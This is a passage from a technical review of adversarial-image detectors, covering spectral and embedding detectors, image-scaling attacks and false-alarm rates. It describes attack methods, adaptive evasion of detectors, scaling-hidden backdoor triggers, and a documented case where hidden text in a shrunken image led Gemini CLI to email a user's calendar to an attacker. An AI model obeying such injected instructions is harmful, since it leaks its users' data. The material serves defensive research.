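It is doubtful, though, that the Fourier transform explains these results. VGG-16's feature maps shrink with depth. Judging by the number of values Harder and colleagues list for each group of layers, the maps in layers 35–39, where the magnitude detector already reaches 93.1% on DeepFool, are 2 by 2, and those in the last layers have a single value. On a 2 by 2 map, the transform produces only the sums and differences of the four-pixel example, and every phase is 0 or π, so the phase detector receives only their signs. A logistic regression on the untransformed values might do just as well, but Harder and colleagues don't report that comparison.

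The deep layers' response may also reflect low confidence rather than tampering. DeepFool leaves the image close to the boundary between two classes, while the network had classified all the clean test images correctly. A detector could therefore score well by flagging images that the network classifies with low confidence, including ambiguous clean ones. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that scores taken from the output may have the reverse problem and miss attacked images that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

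### Where the phase version loses its lead

The full detectors combine six layers spread through the network. On CIFAR-10, the phase version detects the smallest perturbations far better than the input-spectrum detector, which did little better than chance. The table also includes an existing white-box method, the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far a layer's values lie from those typical of the nearest class.

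| AUROC | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-100, DeepFool | CIFAR-100, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer phase | 92.2% | 93.3% | 84.4% | 84.0% |
| Layer magnitude | 80.3% | 77.7% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.6% | 84.6% | 95.3% | 94.7% |

On CIFAR-100 the order reverses, and the phase version comes last. One likely reason is that Harder and colleagues used only the last activation layer for these two attacks on CIFAR-100. If that layer's maps are 2 by 2, as in their CIFAR-10 network, the phases are again only signs, while the magnitudes still record how strongly each filter responded.

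The magnitude version has the opposite problem on CIFAR-10, where adding layers lowered its DeepFool result from 94.8% with the deepest group alone to 80.3% with six layers. Overfitting seems likely, because the six layers supply about 78,000 values per image, based on VGG-16's dimensions, and there were only about 6,400 pairs of images to learn from.

The defender has to choose which of the model's layers to use, and the best choice varies with the attack. *Unity is strength* (2021) found that middle layers were best for detecting FGSM and the last layer for BIM, while for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner the best layer depended on the dataset.

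The phase version transfers well between the two minimal-change attacks. It scored 90.1% when trained on DeepFool and tested on Carlini-Wagner, and 90.9% the other way round. The magnitude version scored 76.9% and 33.1%, the latter well below chance. However, the simple input detector transfers more reliably among FGSM, BIM and PGD, where its lowest score was 97.3%, compared with 87.7% for the phase version.

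### AutoAttack from the inside

Lorenz and colleagues applied the same idea to AutoAttack, using magnitudes only. On ImageNet, reading the feature maps helped a great deal. Their F1 scores and miss rates imply the following, using the same calculation as for the 99.3% headline:

| ε | Black-box recall | Black-box false positives | White-box recall | White-box false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
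| 8/255 | 99.3% | 29% | 98.7% | 5% |
| 4/255 | 91.3% | 45% | 97.3% | 10% |
| 2/255 | 72.0% | 67% | 83.3% | 19% |
| 1/255 | 56.3% | 55% | 69.3% | 35% |

At 8/255, the two detectors catch nearly the same share of attacks, and the white-box detector's advantage is almost entirely that it flags fewer clean images. At 2/255, the black-box detector performs close to chance while the white-box one still works, though its 19% false positive rate would be too high for most services. At 1/255, neither detector is much use, even though AutoAttack still fools the classifier almost every time.

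The gain does not carry over to CIFAR-10, where the white-box detector's F1 score is only slightly higher at 8/255 (99.0% against 98.2%) and is lower at 1/255 (62.5% against 70.8%).

Lorenz and colleagues also ran AutoAttack's four components separately at 8/255. The white-box detector did better than the black-box detector on three of them but worse on FAB-T, which searches for the smallest change. There, the white-box detector had F1 scores of 55% on CIFAR-10 and 52% on ImageNet, while the black-box detector had 60% on both. This difference means little because neither detects FAB-T. On a balanced test, flagging three quarters of the images at random also gives an F1 of 60%.

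On CIFAR-10, Lorenz and colleagues found the early layers of their Wide ResNet more useful than the late ones for all four components, and no layer exceeded 58% on FAB-T. This does not fit the explanation that worked for DeepFool, which implies that FAB-T should also leave its clearest trace in the deepest layers. Lorenz and colleagues could have missed a weak signal because they had only about 1,000 images, far fewer than Harder and colleagues, with up to 327,680 values per image. Or the DeepFool pattern may be specific to VGG-16 or to the way DeepFool stops at the boundary.

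Adversarial training may make attacks harder for white-box detectors to catch. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that attacks on ordinary networks produce unusual values in the early layers, whereas attacks on adversarially trained networks produce values resembling those of clean images.

### DE-FIVE's comparison with known attacks

The white-box half of DE-FIVE makes no use of the Fourier transform. It works on the embedding from the VLM's image encoder. Zhong and colleagues compute its score as follows:

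1. Make 50 copies of the image, each with parts masked at random.
2. Run the copies through the encoder and average their embeddings.
3. Subtract the embedding of the unmasked image.
4. Compare the result with a reference, which is the average of the same quantity over 32 known malicious images.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. An image with high similarity to the reference is probably malicious.

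Zhong and colleagues argue that masking leaves a clean image's content recognisable but disrupts a perturbation, so subtracting the original's embedding from the average embedding of the masked copies measures how stable the embedding is. Their mask ratio of 0.99 makes this hard to believe. If it means that each copy hides 99% of the picture, the copies are nearly blank and their average embedding should be almost the same for every image. The subtraction would then leave mostly the original's own embedding with its sign reversed, and the score would measure how much that embedding resembles those of known attacks. That is worth measuring, but it has little to do with stability. Repeating the test without the masked copies would show whether the score depends on them, and would take one encoder run per image instead of 51.

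On LLaVA-1.6, the results were:

| Detector | AUROC, hidden instructions | AUROC, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral score | 86.5% | 87.3% |
| Embedding score, 32 malicious examples | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| Embedding score, 64 malicious examples | 94.7% | 95.0% |
| Both scores, 32 malicious examples | 95.4% | 95.2% |

### How much the spectrum contributes

The combined score is a weighted sum:

$$S=\alpha S_{\text{spectral}}+(1-\alpha)S_{\text{embedding}}$$

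Zhong and colleagues tried nine values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the best for each kind of attack, which was 0.2 for hidden instructions and 0.1 for jailbreaks. The two scores are not on a common scale, so these weights don't mean that the spectrum supplies 10% to 20% of the information. Cosine similarity always lies between −1 and 1, while the spectral scores of the two clean model images in the previous section already differ by 0.43.

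The weight can be misleading, as a rough model shows. Suppose that each score is normally distributed, with the same spread for clean and malicious images, and that the two scores err independently. Scores with AUROCs of 86.5% and 92.2% could then reach about 96.4% together. After rescaling to equal spread, the best mix would give the spectral score 44% of the weight. An α of 0.2 would then mean only that the raw spectral score varies about three times as widely as the other. The measured 95.4% is not far below 96.4%, so the two scores probably make different mistakes.

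The gain in AUROC shows the spectrum's contribution better than α does. Adding the spectrum raised AUROC by 3.2 percentage points on hidden instructions and 2.3 on jailbreaks. Doubling the reference set instead, by collecting another 32 malicious images, raised it by 2.5 and 2.1 points, so the two changes helped about equally. Zhong and colleagues don't report whether the spectrum still helps with 64 examples, when there is less room for improvement.

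Even these gains may be overestimates, because Zhong and colleagues chose the weights using the same attacks they tested on. The effect looks small for those two attacks, since a weight of 0.1 gives an AUROC of at least 95.0% on both. But a weight of 0.3 lowers the AUROC for jailbreaks to 91.1%, less than the embedding score achieves alone, and the results don't show which weight would suit a third kind of attack. The hidden-instruction test also has only 25 clean images, so moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the AUROC by 4 points, more than the whole gain.

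### Is it training-free?

Besides the malicious reference images, DE-FIVE needs labelled attacks to choose the weight, so "few-shot" would describe the complete system better than "training-free".

Describing DE-FIVE as training-free also overstates its advantage over VLMGuard. Zhong and colleagues count it as a drawback that VLMGuard trains a classifier, but the classifier learns from unlabelled images, so nobody has to identify attacks beforehand. For a defender facing a new attack, labelled examples may be harder to get than computing time. VLMGuard's AUROCs on LLaVA-1.6 were 92.9% and 94.3%, slightly above those of DE-FIVE's embedding score with 32 examples.

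Other detectors need only clean images, including Yun and colleagues' method and the one in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026). The CLIP method learns how CLIP represents clean images, needs a single run of that model, and does not use the classifier it protects.

Most white-box detectors have to change whenever the protected model does. *GraphRectify* (2026) notes that a new network can alter both the number of values a detector receives and their distribution. To rebuild DE-FIVE's reference, the defender only has to run the 32 images through the new encoder. But the attackers computed the perturbations in those images against the old model. They may no longer work on the new one, and the reference would then describe failed attacks.

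### Comparing answers before and after filtering

A detector can also use the model's output without examining its internal activations. It lightly filters the image, runs the model on both versions and checks whether the answer changes. A little blurring should not change the answer for a clean photograph, but it may disrupt a carefully computed perturbation.

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) applies three filters to colour images. One reduces the number of brightness levels from 256 to 32, one replaces each pixel with the median of a 2 by 2 window, and one averages similar patches from a wider area. Each filter's score is the total change it causes in the classifier's probabilities, and the detector uses the largest of the three scores. If a filter changes the probabilities from 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog" to 0.2 and 0.8, its score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a possible 2.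 Xu and colleagues set the detection threshold using clean images, aiming for at most 5% false positives.

On CIFAR-10, this caught all the successful Carlini-Wagner L2 images and 77% of the DeepFool ones, but only 55% of the BIM images and 21% of the FGSM images. Detection from the input spectrum shows the reverse order, with FGSM the easiest to catch and Carlini-Wagner the hardest. Xu and colleagues suspect that their filters can undo small perturbations but not large ones. A defender could sensibly run both detectors to cover more attacks, but would get more false positives. On ImageNet, feature squeezing alone flagged 8.3% of clean images, above the 5% target.

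Using three filters requires running the model four times per image, which is tolerable for a small classifier but takes a lot of compute for a large VLM. An early successor, summarised in the review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), adapts its filtering to the image's entropy and checks only whether the predicted class changes.

*DAD*, by Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty, detects attacks with a trained classifier that reads the model's output, and uses Fourier filtering only to repair the flagged images. For each flagged image, it tries up to eight low-pass filters and runs the model ten times on each filtered version, with small random changes to the network, to see how often the answer differs from the original one. This takes up to 80 runs per image. On CIFAR-10 images attacked with AutoAttack, the method raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from zero to about 40%, so removing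 high frequencies often fails to restore the right answer.

*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) reduces the computation for VLMs by comparing image embeddings before generating any text. It makes ten altered copies of the image by cropping, masking, blurring and JPEG compression, and compares their embeddings with the original's, which takes one batch through the image encoder. The threshold is set so that 95% of clean images pass, and the VLM answers once for each image that passes. For images that fail, the VLM answers eleven times, once for the original and once for each copy, so that a second check can compare the texts. If every image is clean, the average is 1.5 VLM queries per image (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 11). If one image in ten is an attack and the first check flags every attack, the average is about 2.5.

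## Periodic peaks left by image-scaling attacks

The perturbations described so far depend on the model under attack, so a defender can only guess which frequencies they will change. An image-scaling attack instead exploits the software that shrinks a picture before the model receives it. The pattern this attack leaves in the spectrum depends on the size of the shrunken picture, which the defender knows.

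Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced the attack in *Seeing is Not Believing* with a picture of a sheep that turned into a wolf when a classifier's software resized it. They also made 935 images that showed other things at full size but a sheep when shrunk, and sent them to four commercial image-recognition services. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every image a sheep or a goat. Microsoft Azure tagged more than 60% of them as sheep with confidence above 0.9.

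Adversarial training is no help here. The network correctly classifies the picture it receives, but that is not the picture a person would see.

### Why shrinking skips pixels

Many classifiers accept images of only one size, often 224 by 224 pixels. To shrink a larger image, the software computes each new pixel from a few old ones. Write β for the scaling ratio (the old width divided by the new width) and σ for the number of old pixels that the software reads along each axis to make one new pixel. If β is larger than σ, the software skips some pixels entirely. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, identified this as the root cause of the attack. When the ratio is the same in both directions, the share of pixels that the software reads is at most

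$$r\leq\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}$$

They found that σ was 1 for nearest-neighbour scaling, 2 for bilinear and 4 for bicubic in two widely used libraries, OpenCV and TensorFlow, whatever the ratio. Shrinking an image from 896 by 896 to 224 by 224 has a ratio of 4, so nearest-neighbour scaling reads only one pixel in sixteen and bilinear scaling at most one in four. Bicubic scaling can read all of them at this ratio but gives some very little weight. An attacker who starts with a larger image has to control an even smaller share of the pixels.

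The attacker looks for the smallest change Δ to a source image S that makes the shrunken result match a target image T:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \|\Delta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\text{scale}(S+\Delta)-T\|_\infty\leq\tau$$

The tolerance τ is small. Unlike PGD, this attack has no perturbation budget, so individual pixels can change greatly. The changed pixels are hard to see because they are few and scattered. When Quiring and colleagues showed 36 people attack images for OpenCV and TensorFlow, the participants missed most of the hidden pictures at scaling ratios above 5.

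### Twelve pixels reduced to four

Take a row of twelve pixels, each with a brightness of 100. Nearest-neighbour scaling reduces it to four pixels by reading numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9. An attacker who adds 30 to those four pixels gets a small row with a brightness of 130 throughout, although eight of the original twelve pixels are unchanged. The perturbation's Fourier coefficient at frequency u is

$$F_\delta(u)=30\sum_{l=0}^{3}e^{-2\pi i\,\frac{3l\,u}{12}}=30\sum_{l=0}^{3}e^{-2\pi i\,\frac{l\,u}{4}}$$

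At frequencies 0, 4 and 8, every term in the sum is 1 and the coefficient is 120. At every other frequency, the four terms sum to 0. Frequency 8 appears as −4 in a centred spectrum, so the peaks are at 0 and ±4, which are multiples of the small row's length.

A real attacker changes each pixel by a different amount. The perturbation's spectrum is then the spectrum of the four changes, repeated every four frequencies. If the changes are +30, −30, +30 and −30, their spectrum has a single peak at frequency 2, so the long row has peaks at 2, 6 and 10 and none at multiples of 4. A peak exactly at a multiple of 4 therefore appears only if the hidden picture differs in average brightness from the picture it replaces. With real photographs, most of the energy should still be close to multiples of 4, because the difference between two photographs is usually strongest at low frequencies.

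The same reasoning applies to both axes of an image. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, adapted a published model of the 8-pixel grid that JPEG compression leaves, replacing the 8 with the scaling ratio. For an image of H by W pixels that the software shrinks to H′ by W′, they predict peaks at these distances from the centre of the spectrum:

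$$(u,v)=(k_1H',\;k_2W'),\qquad |k_1|\leq\frac{H}{2H'},\quad |k_2|\leq\frac{W}{2W'}$$

Here k₁ and k₂ are whole numbers. Shrinking an image from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224 gives fifteen separate positions to check, excluding the centre, which has a peak in every image. If the scaling ratio is not a whole number, the distance between the pixels that the scaler reads alternates, for example between two and three. This adds smaller peaks, but the main ones stay at the positions given by the formula.

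### Two ways to check the predicted positions

Quiring, Müller and Rieck built two black-box detectors on this formula. Both use the logarithm of the magnitudes in the centred spectrum.

The peak-spectrum detector averages the values in a small square window around each predicted position, leaving out the centre. In the experiments, the windows extended five coefficients in each direction. The detector then calculates the percentile rank of that average within the whole spectrum, and a high rank suggests an attack. Because it compares frequencies within one image, it should be less prone to errors caused by texture than the fixed scores for vision-language models.

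The peak-distance detector divides the spectrum into regions, one for each predicted position. It finds the strongest coefficient in each region, measures its distance from the predicted position, and averages the distances. Power in a clean photograph falls with frequency, so the strongest coefficient will usually be on the side of the region nearest the centre of the spectrum. In a region 224 coefficients wide, this side is more than 100 coefficients from the predicted position. In an attack image, the distance should be close to zero.

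Neither detector needs a fitted classifier. The researchers set each threshold to wrongly flag 1% of the clean images in a calibration set, but they also used attack images to choose the window size.

### Results against static attackers

The experiments covered seven combinations of library and scaling method, using ImageNet photographs of various sizes, all reduced to 224 by 224 pixels. Each combination had 585 attack images and 585 clean ones, half for calibration and half for testing. After shrinking, the whole picture changed in one set of attacks, while in the other only a black box of 225 pixels appeared in a corner.

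The small box represents a backdoor trigger. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) explores using scaling attacks to hide such triggers in training images, where a person checking the images at full size would not notice them. The model learns to associate the box with a class the attacker chose, and the attacker can later get the model to predict that class by showing it the box.

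| Accuracy | Whole picture replaced | Small area changed |
|---|---|---|
| Peak distance | 100.0% | 81.0% |
| Peak spectrum | 99.9% | 89.8% |
| Counting peaks, fixed threshold | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Counting peaks, threshold fitted to data | 76.7% | 49.6% |

The two peak detectors produced no false positives in the whole-picture test. They were still 99.7% accurate when the attacker blended the hidden picture into the original at only 30% opacity.

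Attacks that change only a small area are harder to detect. The peak-spectrum detector had an accuracy of 89.8%, which, with about 1% false positives, means it caught 81% of the attacks. The peak-distance detector caught only 63%. The twelve-pixel example suggests that this is because the height of a peak at an exact multiple is the sum of all the changes, and the box covers only 225 of the 50,176 pixels in the small image. If each pixel changes by the same amount, the peak is about 223 times weaker than when the whole picture changes. Changes in opposite directions also cancel in that sum, which fits the lower accuracy of 78.8% for a rainbow-coloured box. A black circle of 305 pixels was easier to detect, with an accuracy of 93.0%.

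The counting rule in the table comes from *Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), an earlier detector that looked for peaks without predicting their positions. It kept only the low frequencies, counted the bright points and flagged any image with two or more. Its reported accuracy was 98.9% on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked photographs.

Quiring, Müller and Rieck attribute the later score of 50% to peaks in clean photographs, such as those from the bars of a car's radiator grille. Such peaks would cause false positives, but the rule's false-positive rate in their test was 0%. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, it must have missed every attack. It may have done so because it ignores everything outside a circle around the centre, while the nearest predicted peaks for a 224-pixel target are 224 coefficients from it.

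### What it costs to hide the peaks

The same researchers then tested both detectors against adaptive attackers. These are the results for the peak-spectrum detector, with image quality given as the peak signal-to-noise ratio between the attack image and its source (higher means closer):

| Attack | Detector accuracy | Attack success | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture, no evasion | 99.9% | 100% | 23.5 dB |
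| Whole picture, partial evasion | 63.1% | 83.7% | 18.0 dB |
| Whole picture, full evasion | 33.4% | 72.6% | 17.0 dB |
| Small area, no evasion | 87.1% | 77.6% | 43.7 dB |
| Small area, full evasion | 33.1% | 77.5% | 32.8 dB |

The 33.37% accuracy on the adaptive test seems to reflect a test set with about twice as many attack images as clean ones. A detector that labelled every image as clean would score exactly 33.37% on 293 clean images and 585 attacks, so recall had fallen to zero. The researchers remark that inverting the threshold would raise the accuracy to 66.63%, but on these numbers, flagging every image, including the clean ones, would give the same score. A separate threshold for unusually low scores might still be useful.

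The whole-picture attacker pays for evasion because the peaks carry part of the hidden picture. When nearest-neighbour scaling shrinks a row by a whole-number ratio β to a length of W′, each coefficient D(u) of the small row is the average of β coefficients of the long one:

$$D(u)=\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k=0}^{\beta-1}F(u+kW')$$

In the example with twelve pixels, the attacked row has F(0) = 1,320 and F(4) = F(8) = 120. These three values average 520, the sum of four pixels of brightness 130, as the attacker wanted. Without the two outer peaks, the average would be 440, or four pixels of brightness 110. The long row has the same average brightness, so the small row would no longer contain hidden content. Similarly, in the experiments, the shrunken pictures became mixtures of the original and the hidden content as the attackers evaded the detector more fully.

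A small box is damaged less because its energy spreads more widely around each multiple of the target size. Roughly 60% of the energy of a 15 by 15 box falls outside the detector's windows, so the attacker can evade detection and keep most of the trigger. Image quality dropped to 32.8 dB, which is still well above the 25 dB that Quiring and colleagues treat as a strong match.

The peak-distance detector was easier to evade. For whole-picture attacks, its accuracy fell to 50.3% while attack success stayed at 97.7%. If it still had no false positives, it caught only about a quarter of the attacks. For attacks on small areas, it caught almost none, and attack success was 82.7%, no lower than without evasion. Evasion reduced image quality to 18.2 dB for whole pictures and 22.8 dB for small areas. The images lost brightness and contrast but remained recognisable.

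Both detectors use the same peaks but measure different properties. Peak spectrum measures the peaks' strength, which a whole-picture attack partly depends on. Peak distance depends on whether each peak is the strongest point in its region, and the attack works equally well if it is not. Even when theory predicts a signature's position exactly, removing the signature hinders the attacker only to the extent that the attacker's goal depends on the property the detector measures.

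JPEG compression gives a similar contrast. At a quality setting of 50, the success rate of whole-picture attacks fell to 24%, while the peak-spectrum detector was still 96% accurate. Of the attacks on small areas, 74% still succeeded, and the detector's accuracy fell to 71%.

Quiring, Müller and Rieck also tested detectors that compare pixels instead of frequencies. One uses neighbouring pixels to repair those that the scaling software would read, then measures how much the image changes. It was 99.8% accurate on attacks that covered the whole picture but no better than chance on attacks limited to small areas. The researchers expect it to withstand adaptive attackers on whole pictures, because fooling the repair would also require visible changes to the neighbouring pixels. They base this on earlier tests of the repair method and did not attack the detector itself. They recommend combining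 pixel and frequency detectors.

### Scaling that reads every pixel

A defender can also remove the weakness by changing the scaling method. Area scaling divides the image into blocks and averages all the pixels in each block with equal weight. In the attacked row of twelve pixels, it averages 130, 100 and 100 to get 110, which removes most of the attacker's change. Only the rise in average brightness remains, which a viewer would also see.

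Averaging also removes the predicted peaks. When the scaling ratio β is a whole number, averaging over β neighbouring pixels sets the coefficients at nonzero multiples of the target size to zero. Coefficients near those multiples become much weaker but do not vanish, so faint traces of the hidden picture can survive.

Quiring and colleagues tested area scaling against attackers who knew about it. The attackers could still produce the picture they wanted after shrinking, but only by visibly overwriting the original. Image quality averaged 8.6 dB for one type of attack and 6.7 dB for another, well below the 15 dB under which the researchers count an attack as failed. Even when the attackers could choose the source image that best suited each target, the 100 best pairs averaged only 16 and 12 dB.

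Most of the Pillow library's scaling methods offer similar protection because they read more pixels as the scaling ratio increases. People in the study always spotted the hidden picture in attacks on Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling. Its nearest-neighbour method is still vulnerable.

Area scaling is slower than methods that skip pixels, and the remaining traces sometimes keep the classifier from recognising the original content. The repair method avoids the second problem by replacing each pixel that the software would read with the median of its neighbours, excluding other pixels that the attacker could have changed. After this repair, the classifier gave the original image's answer for at least 99.6% of the attack images, and its answer stayed the same for at least 98.9% of the clean ones. But prevention does not reveal that an attack took place, so a company checking a training set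 for tampering would still want a detector.

### Hidden instructions in deployed systems

*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) concluded that these attacks are easy to detect and defeat, and that only some of the preprocessing methods in popular machine-learning platforms are vulnerable by default. Five years later, the security company Trail of Bits used the same weakness against several commercial AI systems. Because vision-language models can follow written instructions, the hidden picture now needs only a few legible words.

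In the main demonstration in Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a user gives an ordinary-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. When the system shrinks the picture, hidden instructions appear, and the model follows them by emailing the user's calendar data to the attacker. The attack also relied on the assistant's connection to Zapier, a service that links applications, because the default configuration for that connection approved every action without asking the user.

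The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image, so the user could not see the text the model received.

Trail of Bits advise developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, to show users exactly what the model receives, and to require confirmation before sensitive actions. They do not consider looking for the least vulnerable scaling method a robust defence, although area scaling held up well in tests by Quiring and colleagues.

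*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) automated this kind of attack with an agent that adjusts the image according to the target model's responses. The attack succeeded 84.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with an average of 32.1% for attacks that did not adapt.

Newer work supports Trail of Bits' caution about relying on the scaling method. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to build words into textures such as foliage or woven cloth. Models did not report the words at 512 by 512 pixels but could read them after heavy shrinking. In a test on one open model, area scaling lowered the attack's success rate only from 68% to 67%. Area scaling protects against changes to a few selected pixels, but the words in this attack seem to be in the local averages, which area scaling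 preserves. The attack also has no regular grid of changed pixels, so there is no reason to expect the predicted peaks, although Zhao and colleagues did not test a peak detector.

The attack needs severe shrinking to succeed often. Across four commercial models, it succeeded an average of 58.8% of the time when the researchers reduced the images to 64 by 64 pixels, but only 17.7% at 128 by 128 and 6.9% at 224 by 224. In a separate test, web agents, which browse and click on a user's behalf, took actions that served the attacker in only about 4% of runs.

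ScaleGuard, the most effective defence Zhao and colleagues tested, reads the text in the full-size image and in nine shrunken versions instead of using the spectrum. It rejects the image if words appear consistently only after shrinking. It cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% and rejected none of 70 clean images, but it requires ten readings per image.

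## False alarms, ordinary image processing and unseen attacks

ScaleGuard rejected none of 70 clean images, but a defence that wrongly rejects 4% of clean images would also reject none of 70 about 6% of the time. A service needs much stronger evidence than that before it relies on a detector, because most of the images it receives are harmless and many have been compressed, resized or edited. The attacks it faces may also differ from the ones in the published tests.

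### One true alarm in a hundred

Suppose a service receives a million images and 1 in 10,000 is malicious. Its detector has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious images | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 clean images | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 100. If π is the share of images that are malicious, R the recall and q the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

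$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)q}$$

For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate q has to fall to about πR, here 1 in 10,000. The AutoAttack detector wrongly flagged about 29% of clean ImageNet pictures, nearly 3,000 times that rate.

Showing that a detector meets such a target takes many clean images. If it flags none of n clean images, its true false-positive rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean images with no false alarms. The peak detectors for image-scaling attacks flagged none of about 293 clean images, which rules out only rates above about 1%. Flagging none of DE-FIVE's 25 clean images would still have been consistent with a rate of 11%.

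Some services can tolerate more false alarms. In VALD, a false positive at the first check leads only to a slower second check, so a rate of 5% is acceptable. That rate would be too high if every alarm blocked a customer or went to a human reviewer.

Combining detectors doesn't remove the trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false positives. Quiring and colleagues combined three detectors for scaling attacks that change a small area. When one detector was enough to flag an image, the combination caught 86.5% of the attacks, with 3.2% false positives. Requiring two of the three removed the false positives but lowered recall to 69.7%.

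### What an AUROC of 87% means in practice

Zhong and colleagues report AUROCs of about 87% for DE-FIVE's spectral score and about 95% for the full system. These AUROCs convert roughly to recall at a fixed false-positive rate under the standard assumption that clean scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and malicious scores follow the same distribution shifted up by d.

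1. The difference between a random malicious score and a random clean one has mean d and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.
2. For an AUROC of 87%, d/√2 = 1.126, so d = 1.593.
3. A false-positive rate of 1% puts the threshold at 2.326, because 1% of clean scores lie above that value.
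4. Recall is the share of malicious scores above the threshold, 1 − Φ(2.326 − 1.593) = 1 − Φ(0.733), or about 23%.

For an AUROC of 95%, d is 1.645 × √2 = 2.326. The average malicious score then equals the threshold, so the detector catches 50% of malicious images.

| AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 23% | 7% | 2% |
| 95% | 50% | 22% | 8% |
| 99% | 83% | 58% | 33% |

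At the rate needed in the example above, 1 in 10,000, even an AUROC of 99% means missing two thirds of the attacks.

Real scores may not follow this model. Recall at a low false-positive rate depends on the highest-scoring clean images, and a few unusual photographs can raise the threshold. *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (2024) reports an AUROC of 88% on ImageNet for a detector of synthetic images. From that AUROC, the model above predicts a recall of 25% at 1% false positives, which is fairly close to the 21% measured after JPEG compression at quality 65.

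A detector's AUROC can stay the same while its error rates at a fixed threshold change. Compression left the same detector's AUROC at 88% but cut its recall from 47% to 21% and its false-positive rate from 7% to 1%. The scores of real and synthetic images had evidently fallen together, which preserved their ranking but left the fixed threshold too high.

### How ordinary processing changes high frequencies

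Sensor noise is the hardest case for a detector that measures average power. A perturbation that randomly moves each pixel up or down by 8/255 has the same expected power spectrum as independent camera noise with a standard deviation of 8/255. A real attack differs from noise because its pixel changes are coordinated with the model's weights, but the power spectrum does not measure that coordination.

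Sharpening can have an even larger effect. Photo software commonly subtracts a blurred copy from the image and adds back a multiple, a, of the difference. The blurred copy contains almost none of the finest waves, so sharpening multiplies their magnitude by 1 + a and their power by (1 + a)². These are the results for the two 224 by 224 model images from earlier, with a = 0.5:

| Expected power at frequency 112 | Textured image | Smooth image |
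|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 381 | 12.5 |
| Random perturbation of 8/255 | 430 | 61.9 |
| Sensor noise of 8/255 | 430 | 61.9 |
| Sharpened | 857 | 28.1 |
| Halved in size, then enlarged again | close to 0 | close to 0 |

Sharpening raises the textured image's power at this frequency by 125%, compared with 13% for the perturbation. The last row shows the opposite problem. Halving the image removes every wave above 56 cycles, including any part of a perturbation in that range, and enlarging the image does not restore them.

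Shrinking alone can make a clean photograph look more suspicious. Camera blur weakens the highest frequencies in a full-sized picture. Heavy shrinking removes those frequencies, so coarser detail, which the blur weakened less, becomes the highest-frequency content of the smaller picture.

JPEG compression removes some of the finest waves from an image's spectrum but also adds peaks. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of cosine waves and rounds their strengths. The rounding is coarsest for the finest waves, so many of those become zero. It also leaves faint edges between neighbouring blocks, which repeat every 8 pixels and add peaks at multiples of 28 cycles in a 224-pixel image.

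The grid of peaks from JPEG compression can coincide with the peaks of an image-scaling attack. When software shrinks an 896-pixel image to 224 pixels, the attack's peaks fall at multiples of 224 cycles and the JPEG peaks at multiples of 112, so every position the detector checks may also hold a JPEG peak. The same happens at scaling ratios of 2 and 8. JPEG peaks are usually faint, but a defender who often receives images that will be scaled by these ratios should test them separately.

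Screenshots contain lettering and window borders, whose abrupt edges produce strong fine waves, next to flat areas that produce almost none. Synthetic images vary with the generator. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency Bias Matters*, compared the average spectrum of real face photographs with those of faces from two image generators, ProGAN and StyleGAN. Both generators produced unusually strong high frequencies, and StyleGAN's spectrum had a checkerboard pattern much like that of images attacked with FGSM at 4/255. Compressing the ProGAN faces or adding noise to them also changed their spectra, mostly at high frequencies. (All the altered images started as ProGAN faces, so part of their difference from real photographs comes from the generator.)

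### False alarms and lost traces

There are few measurements of these effects on detectors of adversarial perturbations. *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) tests a trained detector that records where in the image each frequency is strong. The paper names noise and compression as likely causes of false alarms, and deals with them by adding noisy and compressed images to the clean class during training. The recall and accuracy it reports for ImageNet imply these false-positive rates:

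| Harmless images in the test | Recall | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.6% | 12% |
| With Gaussian noise | 94.1% | 17% |
| With isolated black and white pixels | 92.1% | 17% |
| Compressed | 96.8% | 9% |

Training the detector on compressed images evidently worked. Noisy photographs still caused more false alarms than unaltered ones, although the detector had also been trained on that kind of noise.

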